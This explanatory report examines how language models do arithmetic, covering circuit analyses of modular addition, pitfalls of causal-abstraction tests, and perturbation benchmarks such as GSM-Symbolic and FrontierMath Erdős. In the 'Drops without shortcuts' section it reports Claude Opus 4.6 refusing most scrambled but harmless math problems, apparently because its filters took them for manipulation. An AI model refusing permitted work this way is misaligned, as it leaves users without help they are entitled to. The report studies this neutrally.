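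A neuron can also respond to answers from 900 to 999 while belonging to the hundreds circuit, since the first describes the neuron and the second describes the group it works in. The Clock account describes a third level, the shape of the information passed between layers. A neuron that reads a circular representation with period 10 would appear to respond to a particular last digit.

The two accounts disagree mainly about when the model has the total. In Nikankin and colleagues' account, the combined rules produce it. In the Clock account, earlier MLPs have already combined the two numbers, and later neurons only convert the result into scores for tokens. Those later neurons would appear to apply range and modulo rules to the answer even if a procedure had computed it. Many of the known heuristic neurons fit this description. When Naganna and colleagues classified the shared addition neurons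 in Llama 3 8B on the bare expressions, they assigned about 1,800 labels for properties of the total and about 500 for properties of the numbers being added. Some of Nikankin and colleagues' clearest examples come from layers 29 to 31, long after the point where a probe can read the answer.

Removing such neurons would make the answer wrong on either account, so the ablations can't distinguish between the two. A more direct test would replace the representation of the total at the last position, just before these layers, while leaving the original numbers available at their own tokens. If the later neurons all switch to the rules that fit the new total, they are reading a result the model has already computed, but if many still respond to the original numbers, they are helping to compute it.

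## Can different mechanisms fit the same evidence?

Llama 3 8B is too large for anyone to check every step of a sum. Researchers can check almost every step in small networks that only do modular addition, where totals wrap round (8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12). Even in these networks, they have found what look like two different procedures that both produce perfect scores.

### Adding angles in a one-layer transformer

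In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers *a* and *b* modulo 113. Only 12,769 pairs exist, so they could train on 30% and test on all the rest.

The network places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each one, it works as follows:

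1. The embeddings supply the cosine and sine of *wa* and *wb*.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*) and the matching rule for sines.
3. The output weights compare this angle with the angle of every possible answer *c*, using cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*).

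The five results add up to the answer's score:

score(*c*) = Σₖ αₖ cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where αₖ is the weight of each frequency. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, so the correct answer gets full marks from every circle. A wrong answer can come close on one circle but not on all five. An answer that is 8 too high gets 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. With equal weights, its total is about 1.4, against 5 for the correct answer.

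In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find the products that step 2 requires. Nanda and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in this network. For frequency 14, the signal that the output weights read from the MLP was mainly 44.6 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*), which is close to the equal coefficients that the identity requires. The score formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing everything else cut its loss by 70%.

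The same network had earlier memorised the answers, during its first 1,400 passes through the training data. The circular mechanism then developed over the next 8,000 passes, while the loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and the unseen ones. The usual measures of performance therefore barely reflected the change in how the network produced the training answers.

### The Clock and the Pizza

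The procedure above is the Clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found another in networks that add modulo 59. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with a version whose attention gives every position the same fixed weight. Both learned circular embeddings and solved every problem. But fixed attention can't multiply the two inputs together. It can only add or average them, which puts the result at the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle:

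midpoint = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

On an ordinary clock face, 6 and 8 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies towards 7. 12 and 2 also add up to 2, but their midpoint lies towards 1, on the opposite side of the centre. Every pair with this total has its midpoint on the line through 7 and 1, so the network only has to identify that line. It can do this with absolute values, which are the same for opposite sides and easy for MLP neurons to compute. The approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t* then turns the half-angle into the full angle of the sum. Zhong and colleagues call this procedure the Pizza because the lines divide the disc into slices.

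On one circle, the two procedures score an answer as follows:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, so their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross and the midpoint can't identify the total. The network makes up for this by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When the researchers kept only one circle, the fixed-attention network solved 32.8% of the problems. With three circles it solved 91.4%, while the standard network reached 100% with the same number of dimensions.

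Two measurements distinguished the procedures. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in *a*'s embedding and in *b*'s. The Pizza depends only on the sum of the two positions, so the responses should be identical. *Distance irrelevance* is the spread in the correct answers' scores among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, divided by the spread across all pairs. It should be low for the Pizza, because the difference largely determines the score.

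| Measurement | Pizza prediction | Fixed attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | Near 100% | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | Low | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The researchers also fitted both formulas to the fixed-attention network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, but the Clock formula explained about 75%. A formula can therefore fit quite well even when it describes the wrong procedure, and the error may become clear only when someone fits a competing formula.

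Zhong and colleagues trained networks with different mixes of fixed and standard attention. As the share of standard attention rose, the learned algorithm switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher share. Only 34% of their one-layer networks had circular embeddings, so most were doing something that neither account covers.

### Whether these are two procedures or one

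Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm. They reexamined the input to groups of first-layer neurons that share a frequency in the two published networks. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in this input, and the points formed the disc of midpoints that supposedly identifies a Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

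This is strong evidence against the Clock account's assumption that the standard network finishes adding the angles in its attention layer. It is weaker evidence that the whole computation is the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues stress that neither of the older measurements always separates the two designs. Yet in their own tests, the designs as groups differed very strongly in gradient symmetricity and moderately in distance irrelevance. The team also reports that a few neurons in the standard networks respond directly to the summed angle. Much of Nanda and colleagues' result holds under either account, because in both, the MLP produces a signal for *a* + *b* that the output weights compare with each *c*.

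At a more abstract level, both procedures approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others. One group of neurons in a Pizza network favoured answers roughly four apart. Other groups favour answers with other spacings, and the correct answer is the one they all support. The four invented rules that left only 158 worked in the same way. Networks can therefore share this description and still differ in how they produce each group's preferences.

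The choice of analysis tool can also make mechanisms look more different than they are. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, whereas networks that add use only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this difference to analyzing the multiplication networks with a Fourier transform designed for addition. With the equivalent transform for multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5.

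### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers need a standard that doesn't rely on resemblance to say that a network follows an algorithm. One such standard, *causal abstraction*, requires a mapping from activation patterns to the values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always gives matching outputs.

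Suppose a network adds three numbers by first computing *S* = *a* + *b* and then *S* + *c*. For 2 + 3 + 4, *S* is 5 and the answer is 9. For 1 + 7 + 6, *S* is 8. An interchange intervention copies the activations that hold *S* from the second problem into the first, which should change the network's answer to 8 + 4 = 12. If the network instead starts with *T* = *b* + *c*, swapping the activations that hold *T* should give 2 + 13 = 15. The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, and 1 is a perfect score.

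More than one explanation can fit the same evidence perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced XOR perfectly when run alone. They then assigned logic gates such as AND and OR to the neurons in each circuit. On average, 535.8 assignments per circuit were consistent with the activations, for a total of about 45,500 interpretations.

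They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange accuracy, through 159 different mappings that couldn't be reduced to simpler ones.

Some of the surplus explanations arise because researchers reduce a neuron's activation to two values when it can take more. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. With a cutoff between 0 and 1, the neuron looks like OR, and with a cutoff between 1 and 2, the same neuron looks like AND. A description that allowed all three values would remove this conflict, but not the conflicts between circuits that use different connections.

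It isn't clear how these counts would change in a language model. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on more logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates. A language model is far larger than these networks, which might raise the counts, but it also uses the same weights for many tasks, which might lower them. The problem isn't confined to XOR, because the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

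### Swaps that open an unused path

An interchange test can also succeed by making the network do something it never normally does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three hidden units:

hidden units = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = *x*

The first unit holds *x* but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries *x* to the output.

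Suppose a researcher swaps only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal between the first two units, replacing its value for an input of 3 with its value for an input of 5. The hidden units change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The output changes because the swap adds part of the difference in the first unit to the second unit, which is normally 0 for both inputs. This makes it look as if the diagonal holds the number. If the researcher instead replaces both units completely, the hidden units become (5, 0, 3) and the output stays at 3.

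Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until swapping along it changes the output as predicted, and looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first. In one MLP layer, swapping along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. The reduction fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, although removing it should have made no difference. Swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference.

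The researchers tested the direction on held-out names, objects and sentence templates, but this didn't expose the illusion. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. Checking the size of the change doesn't help much either, because a swap along one direction never moves the activation further than the natural difference between the two runs (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026).

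Comparing the direction with the whole component is a better check. In the residual stream, a direction for the same information reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model usually came to favour the wrong name. The reduction was 127.5% after removing the part that the relevant attention heads can't read, and 123.6% for the whole stream. These figures are close enough to support the claim that this direction carries the information. The same concern doesn't apply to swaps of a number's entire activation, such as those behind the helix results in GPT-J.

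Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an explanation found in this way can still be useful because, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* summarises their argument, it lets researchers predict and control the model's output. This is a good defence of using the explanation to steer the model, but it doesn't show how the model produces an answer when nobody intervenes. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the three-unit network, a different choice of coordinates makes the diagonal the real carrier of the signal, so which direction is "unused" depends partly on how the network is described. In GPT-2, the same change of coordinates would require mixing activations from separate parts of the model, which makes it less plausible.

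### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

In 2025, Sutter and colleagues objected more broadly that a sufficiently flexible mapping can align a network with almost any algorithm. The three-number sum shows how this could happen. Suppose one layer stores *a*, *b* and *c* without adding any of them. A researcher can still describe its state by *S* = *a* + *b*, together with *a* and *c*. For 2 + 3 + 4, setting *S* to 8 while keeping *a* and *c* fixed changes *b* to 6. The rest of the network then adds 2 + 6 + 4 and answers 12, as the algorithm predicts.

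Every such swap succeeds, but only because the mapping does the addition. The rival algorithm also passes. Setting *T* to 13 changes *b* to 9, and the network answers 15. A more flexible mapping could make such swaps succeed for a product, a carry or any other quantity that the stored numbers determine.

One reply is to restrict the mapping, for example to linear directions. This rules out a product, because no linear direction in a layer that stores only *a* and *b* holds *ab*. It still allows *a* + *b*, which is a linear function of the two, so a linear probe can find the total before the model has added them. Another reply is to fit the mapping on some swaps and test it on others, preferably with new kinds of input. This detects a mapping that has memorised its training examples, but the mapping for *S* would pass because it works for all numbers.

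Testing rival algorithms at the same layer with equally flexible mappings is more informative. If *S* and *T* both succeed, we can't tell from the swaps which addition comes first. If only *S* succeeds, and the layer no longer holds *a* and *b* separately, the case for *S* is much stronger. Repeating the search on a network with random weights, as Makelov and colleagues did with one layer, shows how much of the success comes from the search.

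### Judging whether two interpretations are equivalent

If several explanations fit, researchers also need to know which of them really differ. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. It ties each interpretation to a chosen level of detail, so the Clock and the Pizza may be equivalent at one level and not at another.

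Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so they estimate equivalence by comparing two networks. They alter parts of the first network outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged, and then ask whether its activations are more similar to those of the altered copy or to those of the second network. They do the same starting from the second network. If the two share an interpretation, each comparison should be a toss-up. After *n* rounds, with *s* the number of the 2*n* comparisons in which the altered copy was closer,

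congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

In an invented case with 100 rounds, *s* = 110 gives a congruity of 0.9, and *s* = 190 gives 0.1.

Sun and Toneva tested the measure on transformers they built to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four designs sorted the list and two counted its entries. Congruity was high between networks with the same design. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. On the Mary and John task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

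The measure compares networks without identifying the algorithms they use, so it can't be used to choose among the 45,500 interpretations of one XOR network. Using it also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit. If 85 circuits fit equally well, the researcher has to pick one before making the altered copies, and that choice might affect the result. The measure scores similarity by how well a linear transformation converts one network's activations into the other's, so two networks could share an algorithm and still get a low score if they encode its variables in very different ways.

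### What a claim about one circuit can establish

Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B would be no less faithful if another set of components could reproduce the model's behaviour equally well. But faithfulness alone doesn't show that it is the only circuit for addition, or that the labels on its neurons are the only ones that fit.

Explanations aren't all equally good just because more than one fits the evidence. Memorisation can't explain how Nanda and colleagues' final network solved thousands of pairs it had never seen. The Clock and the Pizza both fitted perfect accuracy and circular embeddings, but they predicted different values for other measurements of the same networks, and those measurements revealed differences. Researchers need this kind of test against a specific alternative to show that a model adds in one way rather than another, but not to show only that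 it depends on a particular component.

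## What do altered and new problems reveal about shortcuts?

When researchers test a model by changing the problem instead of the model's activations, each kind of change can expose some shortcuts but will miss others.

### Four kinds of change

The table shows four ways to alter "Tom has 47 marbles and buys 28 more. How many does he have?"

| Change | Altered problem | Correct answer | Shortcut it can expose | Other reasons for failure |
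|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names or wording | Priya has 47 marbles and buys 28 more. | 75 | An answer remembered with the exact text | Unfamiliar format |
| Numbers | Tom has 63 marbles and buys 19 more. | 82 | A remembered answer | Harder arithmetic |
| Irrelevant fact | Tom, whose sister is 9, has 47 marbles and buys 28 more. | 75 | A rule that uses every number in the text | The fact may seem relevant |
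| Required operation | Tom has 47 marbles, 28 more than Ann. How many does Ann have? | 19 | A link between "more" and addition | Comparisons may be harder to follow |

Only the last change exposes the cue model, which adds any two numbers near the word "more". A model that has memorized how to solve Tom's problem, and not just the answer, can also answer correctly when the numbers change by putting the new numbers into the old solution.

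*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) describes question inversion, a change that can reverse the operation needed to solve a problem. In one of the paper's examples, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. An inverted version would give the total and ask for the April sales. But the paper tests only number changes, and the other recent studies discussed here concentrate on names, numbers, formatting and irrelevant facts. There is therefore much less evidence about cues that make a model choose the wrong operation.

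### GSM-Symbolic and the size of the numbers

Much of this work builds on *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025), which researchers at Apple first released in 2024. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. In one of the originals, Sophie has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 rings for her nephew, then buys a tube of balls that brings the total to 62 toys. The tube holds 62 − 48 = 14 balls. The template replaces Sophie, the nephew and all the numbers. The researchers generated 50 versions of each template and gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models. Each prompt included eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their steps. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the highest-scoring next token.

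Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% on the originals to an average of 79.1% on the new versions, and Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw the drops as a possible sign of contamination and hypothesized that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. They also wrote that every model's performance dropped, but in their results GPT-4o barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%) and Llama 3 8B rose slightly (74.0% to 74.6%).

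Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models. A model that misunderstands one version of Sophie's problem will probably misunderstand others, so the 50 versions are not independent tests. They therefore gave each template its own level of difficulty and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, but the other 12 may also have been affected. With only 100 original problems, a score of 87% has a standard error of about √(0.87 × 0.13 / 100), or 3.4 percentage points, so a drop of a few points is hard to detect.

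The new problems also contained larger numbers. In Sophie's template, the total went from 62 to between 100 and 500, and the answer from 14 to between 85 and 200. Długosz and colleagues found a shift towards larger numbers across the whole dataset, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for number size, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

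Larger numbers can lower a score even if the model uses no misleading cue. Suppose a model always sets up Sophie's problem correctly and then has to do two additions and a subtraction. If it gets each step right 99% of the time with small numbers, it solves 0.99³ = 97.0% of such problems. If larger numbers reduce this to 96% per step, it solves 0.96³ = 88.5%. The score falls by more than eight points, about as much as Gemma 2 9B's did, although the model still sets up every problem correctly.

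To separate the two causes, researchers can ask for the expression alone, as Cheng and colleagues did, or have the model write a program for a computer to run, as Długosz and colleagues did. For phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote code but persisted when it worked in reworded natural language, which suggests an arithmetic problem. For Gemma 2B, the drop disappeared when the worked examples first listed the known quantities and the target, so the model may have lost track of what each number referred to. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B showed the drop only with the original prompt, and number size did not explain it. Długosz and colleagues attribute these two cases to learned patterns but acknowledge that they can't rule out extreme sensitivity to formatting.

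More recent models still make mistakes when numbers change. Barker and colleagues altered 732 GSM8K problems and checked each new answer by recalculating it from a formula. GPT-OSS 120B solved 87.8% of the altered problems, DeepSeek-R1 70B solved 80.6% and Gemma 4 31B solved 74.2%. The paper reports these scores as drops of 12 to 26 points from 100%, because it used only problems whose originals GPT-OSS had solved, but the other two models may not have solved them all. On MAWPS, a set of simpler problems, the same method gives Gemma 4 a drop of 1.75 points, even though it scored higher on the altered problems (98.25%) than on the full set of originals (94.47%).

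### Irrelevant facts that may be relevant

The largest drops in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding one irrelevant statement to each problem, which lowered scores by up to 65%. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original problems, so the new study had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 extra statements and GPT-5.5 judge whether each was irrelevant.

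On the full set, the models lost about as much as in the original study. But GPT-5.5 accepted only 117 of the 945 statements. One rejected statement said that three of a basketball player's baskets were actually worth two points instead of three, which a careful solver might well take into account. An accepted one said that four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls. On the 117 problems with accepted statements, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

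This is good evidence that many of the earlier errors came from reasonable readings of ambiguous problems. But the filter may also have made the test easier. If a statement misleads one language model into using it in the calculation, another may judge it relevant, so the filter could have removed the most effective distractors along with the ambiguous ones. Claude Opus, as the judge, accepted about 36% of the statements instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

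### Large flip rates and a small drop

Two studies seem to conflict on how fragile models are. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) found that small edits made three open models fail on 28.8% to 45.1% of problems after they had solved the originals. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 1.3 points on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems.

| | Han and colleagues | Kutakh |
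|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Change | Names, or number format (such as "$5" to "5 dollars") | Names and numbers |
| Problems | 677 pairs | 1,000 pairs, based on at most 100 originals |
| Prompt | A fixed instruction | Eight worked examples |
| Decoding | Greedy | Greedy (temperature 0) |
| Main measure | Right on the original, wrong on the altered problem | Original score minus altered score |
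| Result | 45.1%, 33.5% and 28.8% | 1.3 points |

The measures differ because problems that go from wrong to right offset part of the drop in score. Haiku failed on 18 altered problems whose originals it had solved, but it also solved 5 whose originals it had missed, so its score fell by 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3 points. Haiku's flip rate on Han and colleagues' measure is 1.8%, which is still far below the open models' rates, so the choice of measure explains little of the gap between them.

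Haiku is a stronger and more recent model, but the difference in prompts may matter too. Han and colleagues report a flip rate of 33.5% for Llama 3 8B, whose score barely changed in Mirzadeh and colleagues' tests. If Llama solves 74% of the original problems, at most 26% can go from wrong to right, so a flip rate of 33.5% would lower its score by at least 7.5 points. The two studies must therefore have tested Llama under conditions different enough to change its answers. Długosz and colleagues found that reformatting the worked examples made a version of Llama 3 8B return many empty answers, and an empty answer to an altered problem would count as a flip.

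Random sampling can also produce flips when nobody changes the problem. Many evaluations let the model choose its next token partly at random. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each run, the chance that it is right the first time and wrong the second is

*p*(1 − *p*)

If a model solves every problem with probability *p* = 0.8, on average 16% of its answers flip from right to wrong between two identical runs. Another 16% flip the other way, so the score stays at 80%. Another model could score 80% by always solving 70% of the problems, never solving 10% and solving the remaining 20% half the time. Only 0.2 × 0.25 = 5% of its answers would flip from right to wrong. Researchers who sample answers therefore need to rerun the original problems before they attribute flips to an edit.

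Both studies used greedy decoding, which removes the randomness of sampling but can leave the output sensitive to small edits. When two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, any small edit can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the solution may change with it. If a correct answer becomes wrong this way, it shows that the model was close to failing, but not that it relied on the particular name or format that changed.

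Since the formula *p*(1 − *p*) never exceeds 0.25, instability alone should flip at most about a quarter of answers from right to wrong if the altered problems are no harder for the model than the originals. Han and colleagues' name changes flipped 18.2% to 27.3%, so extreme instability could nearly account for those flips. Their changes to number format flipped 39.6% to 63.1%, so the new format itself made the problems harder for these models.

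Kutakh's smaller effect is also uncertain. If the changes made no difference, the 23 problems on which Haiku's result changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 5 would occur only about 1% of the time, assuming the 1,000 problems are independent. But they come from at most 100 originals, so a few difficult templates could account for most of the failures. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2024) recommends calculations like these, among other statistical checks, for research on language models.

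### Drops without shortcuts and shortcuts without drops

Even a large, statistically reliable drop in accuracy doesn't show what caused it. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without changing the numbers or logic. For example, they reversed the word order or wrote the problem in a zigzag grid. They told the model how to undo the change. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 54% for open models.

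Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, a drop similar to those of the weakest open models, but most of its failures were refusals to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model. The open models' failures need not come from shortcuts either, since a model might fail to unscramble the text, run out of space while trying or solve the recovered problem incorrectly.

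A stable score doesn't rule out a shortcut either. The cue model would do well on any test that keeps "more" in problems that require addition. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and 5,000 problems, so a later model such as Haiku may have trained on them. Its small drop in score shows that it can handle these variations, but it could have learned the solution to each template and still fail on problems with a different structure.

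### Tracing flips through the layers

To find where the flips begin in their three models, Han and colleagues also used early decoding to identify the first layer at which the original and altered problems led to different top-ranked tokens. On average, this layer was earlier when the answer flipped than when it didn't: 9.1 versus 11.6 in Mistral, 13.0 versus 14.7 in Llama and 17.2 versus 19.5 in Qwen.

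They then measured whether the gap between the two runs kept growing. Their *Cascading Amplification Index* is the share of layer-to-layer steps, after the runs first diverge, at which the predictions move further apart. If 20 steps remain after that point and the gap grows at 12 of them, the index is 12/20 = 0.6. Flipped answers had a higher index on average, but the index predicted flips only weakly, scoring at most 0.679, where 0.5 is chance.

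For the first 60 flips in each model, the researchers patched activations from the original problem into the changed tokens, one layer at a time, and checked whether the right answer returned. They also zero-ablated each attention and MLP layer. From the results, they defined three types of failure:

- *Localized*: patching restores more than half of the answers.
- *Distributed*: patching restores fewer than a tenth, and removing an attention layer helps more often than removing an MLP layer.
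- *Entangled*: patching restores fewer than a tenth, and removing an MLP layer helps more often.

| Model | Restored by patching | Type | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43 of 60 | Localized | 27 of 222 (12.2%) |
| Mistral 7B | 3 of 60 | Distributed | 16 of 305 (5.2%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 of 60 | Entangled | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

The repairs in the last column used steering, which adds the average difference between the original and altered activations to the model's activations. Retraining only a few layers gave similar results (11.3% for Llama, 4.9% for Mistral and 7.2% for Qwen). Directly editing MLP weights in Qwen left it with two fewer correct answers than before.

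The repair results, which Han and colleagues take as support for their three types, are weak evidence because there is only one model of each type. Even if the types were unrelated to repair, the localized model would have the best result a third of the time. The gap between Llama and Qwen is also small enough to be due to chance. The distinction between distributed and entangled failures is weak too. Removing an attention layer helped in 27 of Mistral's cases and removing an MLP layer helped in 21, while the figures for Qwen were 24 and 29.

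Qwen's zero recovery in the patching test is surprising. Restoring every changed token at the first layer is almost the same as giving the model the original problem, which it had solved, so most answers should have recovered whatever happens in later layers. The patches may have missed part of the changed text, for instance because rewording moved some tokens to new positions. If so, the difference between Llama and the other two models could partly reflect the patching method.

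The researchers also note that they examined only the position of the final answer, although an edit may cause an error in an earlier step. Even Llama's recoveries show only that the changed tokens carry the disturbance. To show that a flip came from a shortcut, a researcher would have to determine how the model interprets "5 dollars" and predict the wrong answer that follows from that interpretation.

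### Problems with no published solution

A model may have seen an altered problem or its original before, but it can't remember a published solution to an unsolved problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) built a test from unsolved problems for the research organisation Epoch AI. Bloom maintains a catalogue of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. From the 652 that were open in August 2026, he chose those he considered most difficult and interesting, which became 68 statements to prove or disprove. The model must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. It gets one attempt at each statement, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no internet access.

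In the first results, published in September 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved 5. One was a question Erdős asked in 1931. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every selection of numbers has a different sum, and the largest number is half of 2⁴. Erdős asked whether the largest of *n* numbers with this property must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the fraction can be made as small as one likes, so the answer is no.

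By October 29, 2026, the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. This count includes solutions by anyone, human or AI, so it is not a model's score. Many of the solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. None of the models Epoch had tested had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, which was before any of the solutions appeared.

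These models therefore couldn't have recalled a published solution, unless an older one had gone unnoticed, as sometimes happens. Bloom's site changed 111 problems from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that some of them had been solved years earlier. An overlooked solution is less likely for the 68, because most have received much more attention from mathematicians. Astra also solved one problem in six out of six attempts and another in four out of four, and Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression was that each set of proofs contained three distinct arguments. A model reciting one remembered proof would be unlikely to produce three different arguments.

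Failures on this test are harder to interpret, because a model may find a valid argument but be unable to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

Solving an open problem does much more to rule out memorization than to rule out shortcuts in the model's method. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that experts may need time to judge how much is new. The proof must be valid, so its correctness can't depend on a misleading cue the way an answer of 75 marbles can. But the model can test ideas in Lean for hours and discard those that don't work, so it could reach the same finished proof through habits that usually fail or through reasoning that is reliable at every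 step.

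## Does the model compute the intermediate steps?

A model can solve a multi-step problem correctly without computing the intermediate results. Suppose Tom has 47 marbles, buys 28 more and then gives 30 away. The usual solution is 47 + 28 = 75, then 75 − 30 = 45. A model could compute the 75 in its internal activations (hidden states) and write only the 45. It could compute the 75 as it writes its solution and use the written number to get 45. Or it could reach 45 without the 75, for example by combining +28 and −30 into −2 and taking 2 from 47.

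### A model that keeps a running total

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, studied answers without written steps. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 network from random weights on problems such as

a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d, c = ?

Each step after the first combines the previous variable with a new number by addition or subtraction, modulo 23. The training problems had one to five steps. The researchers excluded test problems that began with the same calculations as a training problem, apart from the first step, so the model couldn't recall intermediate results from training.

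When the steps always appeared in the order of calculation, the model solved every test problem with up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, which were longer than any in its training data.

Lin and colleagues then used activation patching to see how the model did this. They swapped in activations from an altered problem and measured how far each swap lowered the correct answer's score. At first they altered only the first number in the problem. The activations that mattered were mostly at the end of each step, and they were in deeper layers for later steps. We would expect this if each result feeds into the next calculation, but the model could also be passing the original numbers along.

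To tell these apart, they changed the numbers while keeping an intermediate result fixed. In the problem above, *d* is 15. It is still 15 if the first two steps become a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10, but it is 9 if the second step is d = a + 4 instead. Swapping in activations from the *d* = 15 version affected the answer during the first two steps and had much less effect from the third step on. With the *d* = 9 version, swapping in later activations still affected the answer. This is good evidence that the model computes *d* and that later steps use it instead of the numbers that produced it.

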